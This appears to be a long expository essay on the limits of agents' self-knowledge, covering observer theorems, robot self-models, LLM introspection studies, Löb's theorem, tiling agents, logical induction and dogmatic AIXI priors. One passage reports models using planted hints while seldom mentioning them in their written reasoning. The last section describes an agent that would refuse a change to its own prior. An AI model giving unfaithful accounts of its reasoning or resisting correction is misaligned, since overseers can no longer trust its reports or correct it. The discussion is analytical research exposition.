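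Suppose the recorder is a pointer and the outside world is a particle, and each can be anywhere between 0 and 1. One could code both positions in a single number by alternating their digits. If the pointer is at 0.1357… and the particle at 0.2468…, the code is 0.12345678…. There are as many pointer positions as there are pairs of pointer and particle positions, so in principle the pointer has enough readings to give every state of the whole system its own code.

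When the pointer moves to 0.12345678… to display the code, the code becomes wrong, because it gives the pointer's position as 0.1357…, which the pointer has just left. The pointer is part of the system it describes, so a complete and correct description must include the pointer's own present position. Breuer's theorem depends on this consistency requirement, not on the number of readings.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let *R*(*s*) be the recorder's reading when the whole system is in state *s*. Since the recorder is only a part of the system, there are two different states *s* and *s′* with the same reading. Now assume that the recorder could identify both, with a reading *r* that means "the system is in state *s*" and a reading *r′* that means "the system is in state *s′*". For these readings to be correct when they occur, *r* must be the recorder's reading in state *s*, and *r′* its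 reading in state *s′*. Therefore

$$r=R(s)=R(s')=r'$$

One reading would have to mean two different things, so the recorder can't identify both states.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem applies only to present states, so the pointer at 0.12345678… can correctly encode where it and the particle were a minute ago, before it moved. An observer can also learn any particular fact about the outside world. In the three-bit system, for example, the recorder can copy the outside bit into its own first bit.

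If copying always works, the first and last bits agree, so only the states 000, 010, 101 and 111 are possible. Each gives the recorder a different reading, so the recorder can identify the state of the whole system. This does not contradict Breuer, because the recorder has to distinguish only these four states, not all eight.

However, the recorder has to assume that the copying worked. If the copier fails and leaves the system in state 001, the recorder reads 00, as it would in state 000 with a working copier. It could use its second bit for another copy and treat any disagreement between the two as a sign of a fault. This would reveal a fault in one copy, but if both copies failed in the same way, the recorder would again read 00 in state 001. Similarly, a robot with two thermometers can discover that one of them has drifted, but not that both have drifted together.

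An outside observer with three bits of memory could record all three bits of the system, detect that the copier had failed, and report this to the recorder. But the recorder has only two bits in which to store the message, and storing it changes the recorder, so a full description of the system would be out of date once the recorder received it. The theorem also applies to the observer, which can't distinguish all the states of the larger system it forms with the recorder.

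The outsider's advantage is even bigger in quantum mechanics. When an observer measures a quantum object that is in a superposition (a combination of two states), the two together can end up in a superposition too. Some states of this larger system differ only in how the two outcomes interfere with each other. Mayburov notes that in Breuer's theory the observer inside can't detect this difference, but an outsider could with a suitable measurement on the object and the observer together. Nobody can perform such a measurement on a person, though quantum mechanics allows it in principle.

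Physicists disagree about how much follows from results of this kind. Supporters of relational quantum mechanics, which holds that a system has properties only in relation to other systems, have used one such theorem to argue that it is meaningless to speak of a system's correlations with itself. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) replies that the theorem shows only that one can't work out the state of the whole system from the state of the apparatus alone. An observer can't fully describe itself, but that is no reason to think that anything different happens to it physically.

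The modest reading also seems the right one for robots. Two states of a robot may differ only in the position of one atom in its casing, and it makes no practical difference if the robot can't tell them apart. The theorem guarantees that every observer misses some distinction, but it gives no reason to expect a robot to miss a loose wheel, which leaves traces throughout its sensor readings.

### Judging one's own reliability

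A related argument in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) comes closer to the problem of the faulty copier. The paper defines a perfect observer of a property as one that gives the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in. A gauge stuck on "yes" is right about half the time, but it isn't a perfect observer because it would show "yes" even if the property were absent. Aerts then treats the ability to observe something perfectly as a property that an observer may or may not have, and concludes by a diagonal argument that every observer has properties it can't observe perfectly. The stuck gauge gives an idea of the difficulty, since it would also show "yes" if it had to report whether it was working.

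Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses a version of Cantor's theorem to argue that any system with more than one property has properties it can't express from within. The two-bit recorder, for example, has four states, and each property it might have corresponds to a set of those states, such as the set in which both bits agree. There are 16 such sets but only four readings to name them. Adding memory widens the gap, since a third bit gives 8 readings and 256 sets.

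Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, ask how much an observer can learn about something other than itself if the observer is also a physical system. They model a simple world of classical particles, where every measurement is a physical interaction. For instance, a pointer might shift by an amount equal to a particle's position. If the pointer started at 2 and ends at 5, the particle was at 3. Someone who sees the pointer at 5 but doesn't know where it started has learned nothing about the particle.

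The limits Gonda and colleagues find depend on what an observer knows about how its instruments started out. An observer with access to its own complete state but only partial information about its instruments' initial states can learn at most half of the variables that describe the object. If repeating a measurement must give the same result, some limit remains for every observer with complete access to its own state. The observer also cannot improve its starting information by itself, because no physical process in this world makes an instrument's initial state more certain.

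The observer in this model also needs to know which interaction took place, which Gonda and colleagues treat as background information that need not be in the observer's record. The three-bit recorder used the same kind of information when it relied on its copier. A robot with perfect access to its memory can still misread it if the sensors that filled the memory no longer work as they did when the robot left the factory.

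### Robots that learn their own bodies

A walking robot has to know roughly where its legs are and what happens when it moves them, but it can ignore most of its physical state. It can learn what it needs to know by moving its legs. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated this in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), with a four-legged robot that did not know in advance how its parts fitted together.

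The robot modelled its own body using only data from its motor commands and the sensor readings that followed them. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted and generated several models that fit the result. It then looked for a movement for which the models' predictions differed as much as possible, because testing it would eliminate more wrong models than a random movement would. After several such tests, it used its best model to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the sensor readings stopped matching the model. The robot revised the model and worked out a different gait without anyone telling it what had happened.

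Choosing the most informative movement works well on a laboratory floor, but at the edge of a cliff that movement might destroy the robot. The robot would again need somebody who knew which movements were safe.

*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), a later paper from Lipson's group, describes a robot arm that learned its shape from cameras placed around it. The self-model predicts which points in space the arm occupies from its joint angles, to within about 1% of the arm's workspace. This is accurate enough to plan movements around obstacles.

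To detect damage, the robot compares the self-model's mismatch with the body the cameras saw earlier to its mismatch with the body they see now. If the mismatch has grown a lot, something has changed. To identify the kind of damage, the robot then runs the self-model backwards, searching for the settings that would best explain what the cameras see. The researchers found that the robot could update the self-model from several new observations instead of starting from scratch.

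The cameras around the arm are a kind of outside observer. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation (2022)* describes a four-legged robot that does without one. It carries a single camera that points at the ground. One neural network, the self-model, predicts how the robot will move from the camera's images and the motor commands. Another uses only the images to estimate how the robot actually moved. When the researchers replaced the right hind leg with a damaged one, the predictions no longer matched the estimates. The robot then retrained its self-model until they did, and used the new model to walk forward.

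A more recent system from the group needs even less. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson report that a robot can learn a model of its shape and movements from brief video recordings of itself, much as a person might by watching themselves in a mirror. The robot could also notice damage and adapt to it.

All these robots depend on their sensors. The four-legged robot assumes the movement it estimates from the camera is correct and adjusts its self-model to fit. If somebody knocked the camera crooked, the robot might learn to compensate for leg damage that never happened. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, tested a milder version of this problem by adding blur and several kinds of noise to the images. Existing visual methods became noticeably worse at predicting the robot's shape, planning its movements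 and recovering from damage. Cluttered backgrounds also caused trouble, because the system had to work out which part of the picture was the robot.

Rezvani and colleagues restored nearly the original performance by cleaning up the images while preserving the outline of the robot's body, and by using a program to separate the robot from its surroundings. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew what kinds of noise to expect, so the robot did not have to detect for itself that its vision was failing.

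### Language models and privileged access

Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, can answer questions about themselves fluently. Their answers are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the training text is full of descriptions of language models. Researchers therefore ask whether a model has what philosophers call privileged access, which is knowledge about itself that an outsider with the same evidence could not find out. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, you know that you are hungry without watching yourself eat.

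In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of its answer to a question would be. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions, but the first model predicted itself more accurately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, takes this as a sign that the model uses internal information that its behaviour alone does not supply. However, the ability did not carry over from simple tasks to more complex ones.

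The result may not require anything like looking inward. A model can predict the second letter of its answer by starting to work out the answer, as the delivery robot predicts its route by starting to choose one. The other model has to imitate the first model's way of answering. Whether to call this self-simulation "introspection" is partly a matter of taste, but it would help an agent predict what it is about to do.

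Other experiments have trained models to describe their own internal activity, and these models also explain themselves better than they explain other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that this is because each network represents information in its own way. To explain another network, a model must first learn to translate that network's format, which it doesn't need to do for its own. This advantage doesn't show that the model has a special faculty for observing itself.

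Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language, an area where models ought to be strong. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure directly which of two sentences it rates as more probable. They can also ask it which one is grammatical. If models could consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match other models' probabilities. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, so although the models gave reasonable answers about grammar, they apparently did not do so by inspecting themselves.

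It is easy to mistake inference for introspection. One example involves temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But high temperatures produce noticeably strange sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes how Song and colleagues followed this up and concluded that the model relies on surface cues available to any reader.

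Whether access counts as privileged also depends on what an outsider is allowed to do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* discusses models that report how much weight they give different considerations when making choices. An outsider who sees only one conversation could not know these weights, but one who can present the model with many choices can estimate them from its answers, which is how the researchers measured them.

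An outsider can sometimes detect a model's biases better than the model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts an experiment in which researchers gave models examples of multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always the first option. The models then began to favour the first option. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer, and the models used them but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. An outsider can find such a bias by rearranging the options or removing the hint, but a model that relies on its own account of its reasoning would often miss it.

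### Planting a thought

A self-report is easier to check when the researcher has caused the state it describes. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic used this approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), with a method called concept injection. The researcher first finds a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as bread, by comparing the network's activity when it reads about bread and when it reads about other things. The researcher then adds this pattern to the network while it processes an unrelated conversation, and asks whether it notices an unusual thought.

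Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must also depend on the state, so that changing the state would change the report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training fails this condition, though the description is true. The state's influence on the report must stay inside the network, which excludes a model that reads its own earlier output and notices that it keeps mentioning bread. Finally, the model must recognise the state in some way before putting it into words, so an urge to say "bread" that simply comes out as "bread" does not qualify.

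The best model in these tests, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and only when the injection was at a suitable strength and place in the network. Its correct answers are hard to explain as lucky guesses because it could have named so many other concepts. The experiment resembles Wyeth's proposal to warm a robot's chip and let the robot learn from the disturbance, except that Lindsey looked for an ability the models already had.

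Later work has begun to identify the mechanisms behind these self-reports. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection (2026)* keeps the visible text the same and changes only the model's hidden activity, at a position that varies. Some internal components influence whether the model reports an intervention, and others influence which position it names. This is better evidence than a correct answer alone, because intervening on those components changes the report.

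*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection (2026)* trains models to report simple internal signals and finds that the components that detect anomalies also help to report signals that nobody injected. If the same holds more widely, we could learn something about how models report their ordinary activity from experiments with injected signals. The results do not settle whether models have privileged access before such training. To test that, researchers would have to train a different model to predict the first model's reports and see whether it did as well as the first model.

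## Assumptions a reasoner cannot check

An agent that examines itself has to take something for granted. The three-bit recorder relied on its copier, and the walking robots relied on their sensors. An agent can check a doubtful sensor against another one, but it can't set aside its own reasoning in the same way, because it would have to use reasoning to judge the replacement. Philosophers knew about this problem long before robots existed, and its best-known version is Lewis Carroll's humorous dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles".

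### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has Achilles try to argue the Tortoise into accepting a small step from Euclid. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Two things that are equal to a third are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to a third thing.

The conclusion is (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the claim that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant the missing claim as well:

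- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants C at once and has him write it in his notebook. It now accepts A, B and C, but it still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from the three, so the Tortoise has him write that down too, as D. In general, if *C*₁ is the first claim he adds, the next one is always

$$C_{n+1}:\quad (A\wedge B\wedge C_1\wedge\dots\wedge C_n)\to Z$$

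The Tortoise accepts every such claim but still does not accept the conclusion Z. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to write down C, because the Tortoise lacked a habit of drawing conclusions and Achilles gave it another premise instead. Similarly, suppose the delivery robot's database contains the sentences "the road is icy" and "if the road is icy, drive slowly". Nothing happens until some routine in the processor combines the two. An engineer could add a third sentence, "whenever the database contains a conditional and its first half, add the second half", but without the routine, that sentence would have no effect either.

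Following a rule and believing that it is correct can therefore each occur without the other. A child who hears that the shop is shut on Sundays, and that today is Sunday, concludes that the shop is shut without any opinion about logic. A logician who hears the same might be certain that this form of inference is valid, yet fail to draw the conclusion and go to the shop. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something", and that no set of written rules can fully capture how to apply rules.

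Carroll did not draw a moral himself. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), serious logicians had responded immediately to another paradox he published a year earlier, but nobody published a reply to this one in his lifetime. Many philosophers have replied to it since.

### Trusting a rule without an argument for it

If nobody can argue the Tortoise into following a rule, it is unclear what entitles the rest of us to follow one. The same question arises about learning from experience. We expect the sun to rise because it always has, but the only obvious reason for relying on the past is that doing so has worked before.

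Bayes' rule doesn't settle which assumptions a reasoner should start with, as Yudkowsky shows in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn, and three are red and six are white. If you began by thinking that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, and that the proportion stays fixed, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you began by thinking that the urn held ten balls of each colour, it is 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. In the second case, each white ball you draw makes you expect fewer white ones. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that reason like this about everything, so that the more often something happens, the less they expect it to happen again. They keep using this method even though it has always failed, because they take its past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time.

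He himself treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question, asking how well his brain works in practice and how it came about. Natural selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, which is a reason to doubt their mathematics, but it would also have eliminated brains that learned the opposite of what experience taught. He uses his brain to examine itself because he has nothing else to use. He denies that this justifies every circular argument. It would also be circular to believe a sheet of paper that says "everything on this sheet is true" and "a helium atom weighs 20 grams". But when we ask how the writing got there, we find nothing that connects it with helium atoms, whereas we can tell a plausible story about how brains came to match the world.

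Yudkowsky uses induction to argue that induction works. His argument looks less circular than it might because he doesn't list "induction works" among his premises, but the backward creatures can defend their method the same way. Their method has always failed, so by that method it should succeed next time. The story about natural selection won't persuade them, since it is about the past. Yudkowsky more or less accepts this, and remarks that no argument could persuade a rock. His account usefully explains how people who already learn from experience can improve their methods, but it doesn't show why they were right to learn from experience in the first place.

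Paul Boghossian argues that a person can blamelessly follow a rule of logic without first having justified it. He holds that to have the concept "if", you must be disposed to reason from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q", a rule called modus ponens. You can't be expected to justify the rule before you use it, because you could not have thoughts containing "if" until you were using it. Timothy Williamson objected that people can understand a word without following its supposed rules. The logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens, and though he may have been wrong, he plainly knew what "if" means. Some words also have rules that nobody should follow, such as Arthur Prior's invented connective "tonk", which lets you infer any statement from any other. Boghossian can exclude such defective concepts, but a reasoner would then need some way of telling that its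 own concepts are not defective.

Crispin Wright holds that every inquiry has presuppositions which the inquirer has no reason to doubt and could support only by relying on others that are no more secure. He argues that we are entitled to trust these presuppositions without evidence for them. On this view, a robot that measures the temperature of a road is entitled to trust that its thermometer is not part of an elaborate deception. The difficulty, which Wright calls "leaching", is that the risk of a presupposition being false seems to spread to whatever rests on it. If the robot only has permission to trust the thermometer, it is hard to see how it can have more than permission to believe the road is icy.

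Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that such certainties are beliefs that need a warrant. In notes published after his death as *On Certainty*, he compared them to the hinges of a door, which must stay put if the door is to turn. Someone who seriously doubted that the Earth existed a hundred years ago would have to reject the documents and ruins that historians use to test anything, which would not make them a more careful historian. This describes well how people behave, but people can have different hinges. Wittgenstein considered a tribe that consults an oracle where we would consult a physicist, and thought that reasons would eventually run out and give way to persuasion. His account explains where doubt stops, but it doesn't assure the tribe or the physicist that they have stopped in the right place.

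David Enoch and Joshua Schechter offer a practical justification. A rational being cannot opt out of some projects, such as making sense of its surroundings and deciding what to do. They argue that we are justified in using a basic method if such a project could succeed by that method and could not succeed if the method didn't work. This excludes tonk, because no such project needs it. But needing a method to work is not evidence that it does. If there is only one road to the customer, the delivery robot has good reason to try it, but that doesn't make it reasonable to think the road is open.

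None of the five would persuade the Tortoise to accept Z, and Yudkowsky's remark about the rock suggests that we shouldn't expect them to. Engineers building an agent therefore have to install at least one rule of inference and one way of learning as working parts. The agent can examine these later, but only by using them.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky also observes that any reason to doubt a holy book is an equal reason to doubt the book's assurance that it is true. Such an assurance is therefore worthless as evidence. In a formal proof system it is also harmful, because a system that can prove that all its theorems are true can prove every statement.

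The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for the statement that *T* has a proof of φ. This is a statement about strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so *T* can reason about it. One would like *T* to prove □φ → φ, meaning that if φ has a proof, φ is true. Löb showed that this is possible only when it is unnecessary:

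$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, built by much the same trick as a program that contains its own text. ψ amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Each of the following lines is a theorem of *T*:

$$\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & \psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to\varphi) && \text{by the choice of } \psi\\
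2.\quad & \Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi) && \text{from 1, applied to proofs}\\
3.\quad & \Box\psi\to\Box\Box\psi && T \text{ can verify a proof it has}\\
4.\quad & \Box\psi\to\Box\varphi && \text{from 2 and 3}\\
5.\quad & \Box\psi\to\varphi && \text{from 4 and the assumption } \Box\varphi\to\varphi\\
6.\quad & \psi && \text{from 5 and 1}\\
7.\quad & \Box\psi && \text{because line 6 has a proof}\\
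8.\quad & \varphi && \text{from 5 and 7}
\end{aligned}$$

Line 5 is the first to use the assumption that φ is true if it is provable. Before that, *T* has shown that if ψ is provable, so is φ. The assumption lets *T* conclude that if ψ is provable, then φ is true. This conditional is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has proved ψ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. Proving "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof. By the theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

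*T* can still be reliable, and an agent can still use it. Like the child who works out that the shop is shut, the agent can follow the rules of *T* without any view about whether *T* is sound. It has a problem only when one of its decisions depends on such a view.

### Approving a successor

The decision to build a better robot is of that kind. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

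Suppose the delivery robot takes an action *b* only if it has proved in *T* that *b* will get the parcel delivered, written *b* → *G*. It now designs a faster robot with the same rule and the same system *T*. Before building the new robot, the old one has to prove that this will get parcels delivered. From the new robot's program, it can prove that the new robot will do *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*. It still has to get from there to *b* → *G* itself, and for that it needs

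$$\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G)$$

By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for those actions where it already proves *b* → *G*. The old robot would therefore have to prove in advance that every action open to the new one delivers the parcel, but driving into the river won't deliver it. The old robot also can't rule out that action by proving that *T* has no proof that it delivers the parcel, because this would prove that *T* is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything.

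An old robot that could work through the new robot's calculations and see which actions it will choose would avoid the difficulty, but it would have little need of a faster robot. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term "Vingean principle" for the requirement that a useful result about trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and has to judge it by its general properties. The safety theorem for realistic agents in the section on self-modification avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent already knows what every change would lead to.

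A partial remedy is to give the old robot a stronger system than the new one. If *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, a robot that uses *T*₁ can approve one that uses *T*₀. But each generation then has a weaker system than the one before. A robot that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 descendants, but the last one uses *T*₀ and cannot approve a successor this way. A robot that never builds or rewrites anything avoids this problem, because it can act on whatever it proves later without having to decide beforehand whether doing so is a good idea.

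### Trust in degrees

Löb's theorem is about proof, but people seldom demand a proof before they trust somebody. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilities. The argument above needs complete trust at line 5, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is only 99% confident in its own conclusions.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a detailed theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises them day by day. It works like a betting market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the program's probability for that statement. The program simulates traders with different strategies for spotting mispriced statements, and sets prices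 so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

One result concerns the trust that logic forbids. Let 𝔼<sub>now</sub> be the inductor's present expectation and *P*<sub>later</sub> its probability on some later day. Speaking roughly, as Garrabrant and colleagues do themselves,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p$$

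Suppose φ is the statement that a new route planner will never get caught in an endless loop, and the inductor gives it a probability of 30% today. If the inductor conditions on its giving φ more than 95% after another month of computation, its probability for φ rises to at least about 95%. It treats its later probabilities as better informed than its current ones. Another theorem rules out changes that it can predict, so today's 30% must be the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, weighted by their likelihood. For example, it might expect a 25% chance of reaching 96% and a 75% chance of falling to 8%.

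If the inductor trusted its later probabilities exactly, the paradoxes would return. Let φ be the statement that the inductor will later give φ a probability below 50%. If it later gives φ exactly 50%, φ is false, so today's probability for φ on that condition should be near zero, not the 50% that exact trust would require. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by blurring the condition, so that a later probability just above the threshold *p* counts only slightly and the weight rises smoothly to one as the probability increases. If the inductor learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ roughly 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the inductor access to its later beliefs with limited precision. For a similar statement about the inductor's probability on the same day, with a threshold of 80%,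 the inductor has the kind of stable forecast that the contrarian robot at the fork lacked, because the probability settles so close to 80% that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

The inductor also comes to trust its proof system from experience. If the system is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no proof within the length limit for day *n* leads to a contradiction, whatever computable rule sets the limit and however fast it grows. A program that assumed every system was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would achieve this too, but it would go on trusting a faulty system for a very long time. The inductor learns to distrust any recognisable series of faulty systems in good time, even when the shortest contradiction in each is enormous. It can also learn to trust systems stronger than its own, so its trust does not have to weaken like that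 of the robots with the numbered systems.

A logical inductor never assigns probability 0 or 1 to the claim that its proof system is consistent when proofs can be any length. This seems right. The inductor works without the guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out, which shows that the guarantee was less necessary than it looked.

The theorems behind this repair hold in the long run but don't specify when the inductor will have learned to trust itself, so a robot that has to decide about its successor this week can't tell from them whether it has reached that point. They also assume that the later beliefs come from the same program running correctly. If radiation changes the program, the theorems don't apply to what it believes afterward.

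### From trusting beliefs to trusting choices

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still not trust its later choices. Demski and colleagues study this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation. In their example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its first choice, and then chooses again. The agent knows the rules and which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

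Green is best, but an agent that decides each round separately may still press red. Suppose it believes with 80% probability that it presses red in the other round. Red is then worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green 0.2 × 10 = $2, so it presses red. It reasons the same way in the other round, which makes its pessimistic prediction about itself correct. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself if it could.

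Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself if two assumptions hold. The first is fairness, which means that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. A seller who refused to deal with robots written in a particular programming language would break this assumption, but one who read a robot's program only to predict whether it would pay would not. The second assumption excludes problems like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with the result, because it depends mostly on this second assumption. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

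They then look for a version in which the agent reasons about its other choices more realistically. One of the new assumptions is called "Faith in Joint Argmax". Roughly, the agent must believe that leaving another choice to its own calculation, whose result it doesn't yet know, is at least as good as any particular choice it could name now. This is closer to what trusting a cleverer successor involves, but the agent still assumes it rather than finding it out.

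### A prior that forbids experiments

The backward creatures with their urn had a bad prior, but they kept receiving evidence of failure. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a prior that keeps an agent from ever receiving such evidence. AIXI's universal prior favours short programs, and a program's length depends on the choice of universal computer, which is roughly a choice of programming language. This choice can matter enormously for an agent that acts, though it matters little for prediction alone, where changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of errors.

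Choose any computable policy π, such as driving round the depot car park for ever. Take an ordinary universal prior, with its mixture of environments ξ, and construct a further environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces exactly the observations and rewards that ξ predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever. Now form a new prior that gives most of its weight to ν:

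$$\xi' := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. It still counts as universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Their theorem is that after any history *h* in which the agent has followed π, the action prescribed by π is the only optimal one, provided that

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon$$

The left side is the future reward expected from following π under the ordinary prior, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy therefore doesn't have to be good, but its expected reward can't be very low.

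The proof is a short calculation. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Following π has the same value in both, and that value is more than ε. Any other action is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its average value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε at 0.01, the robot is about 99% sure that leaving the car park leads to hell. If it expects a reward of 0.02 from the car park, it stays, even though the next street might yield 0.9, because the expected reward from leaving is below 0.01. If the expected reward from the car park falls to 0.005, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will stay. If the ordinary prior would expect 0.6 from the next street, leaving is worth 0.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.0059. That is more than 0.005, so the robot leaves.

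Years of driving round the car park will not weaken the prior, because both hypotheses predict that each lap will be uneventful. AIXI becomes very accurate at predicting what will happen if it carries on as before, but it learns nothing about the next street. The robot on the cliff path was in the same position. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent deliberately uses much the same imaginary world as a reason to avoid unfamiliar actions. Unlike the dogmatic agent, it has a mentor to show it which of its fears are groundless.

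Leike and Hutter show that in a task that awards 1 point for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. They also show that AIXI with the wrong prior can score close to the lowest possible value on a standard measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. If the prior in the measure itself is suitably chosen, doing nothing scores close to the highest possible value. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the theorem to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture, by pairing every environment with a copy that also contains a hell.

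A second construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps *m*. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, every program on the new computer begins with *m* extra bits, one for each step, and each bit determines whether the computer swaps the two actions at that step. All strings of extra bits have the same weight, so the agent's choice has an even chance of being swapped at every step, and learning about earlier swaps doesn't help predict the next one. Every policy is then equally good, and AIXI follows its tie-breaking rule.

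### Is there a natural prior?

The indifference prior looks absurd, because for a life of a million steps its shortest program would have to be more than a million bits long. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss as one that nobody would choose. With ε at 0.01, the rigged computer can run any program written for the ordinary one with only seven extra bits. The number of extra bits the ordinary computer needs to run the rigged one's programs depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the policy, and driving in circles is easy to describe.

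One might require that a computer be natural, meaning that other computers can imitate it with a short program. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of computer to measure against. They also mention Markus Müller's attempt to rate all universal computers against one another, using a weighting that stays the same when each computer passes its weight on to those it can easily imitate. He found that no such weighting exists. This leaves a regress, in which every standard for accepting a prior needs a further standard behind it.

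Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding a component such as Thompson sampling, so that the robot would eventually drive out of the car park and find that nothing terrible happens. But an agent that explores this way will test its well-founded fears as well as its groundless ones. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp, an agent built to explore enough, has to do things that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The problem is mild only if the agent's hypotheses exclude permanent hells altogether. In one important class of environments where every mistake is recoverable, an ideal Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead learns to act optimally.

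### Revising an assumption from within

The three cases differ in how much a reasoner can do about its own assumption. It can do the most when the assumption concerns a proof system. A single contradiction would refute the system, the reasoner can search for one as long as it likes, and a logical inductor can adjust its confidence as the search goes on. Löb's theorem prevents the reasoner from certifying the system once and for all, but the reasoner can still notice that something is wrong.

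A reasoner can also revise its rules of inference, though only a few at a time. Some mathematicians have given up the principle that every statement is either true or false, and they argued their way to that decision using the rules they kept. McGee reasoned his way to doubts about modus ponens. Nobody can suspend every rule and then decide which to readopt, because deciding requires rules. No argument can therefore move the Tortoise from its position in either direction.

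The dogmatic prior is in one respect the most fragile of the three assumptions, because one pleasant surprise outside the car park would reduce the probability of ν to zero. But the agent is less likely to correct it than the other two, because its own choices prevent that surprise. Being able to rewrite its prior would not help, because the agent would judge the new prior by the old one. It would predict that a robot with the new prior would leave the car park and go to hell, so it would refuse the change.

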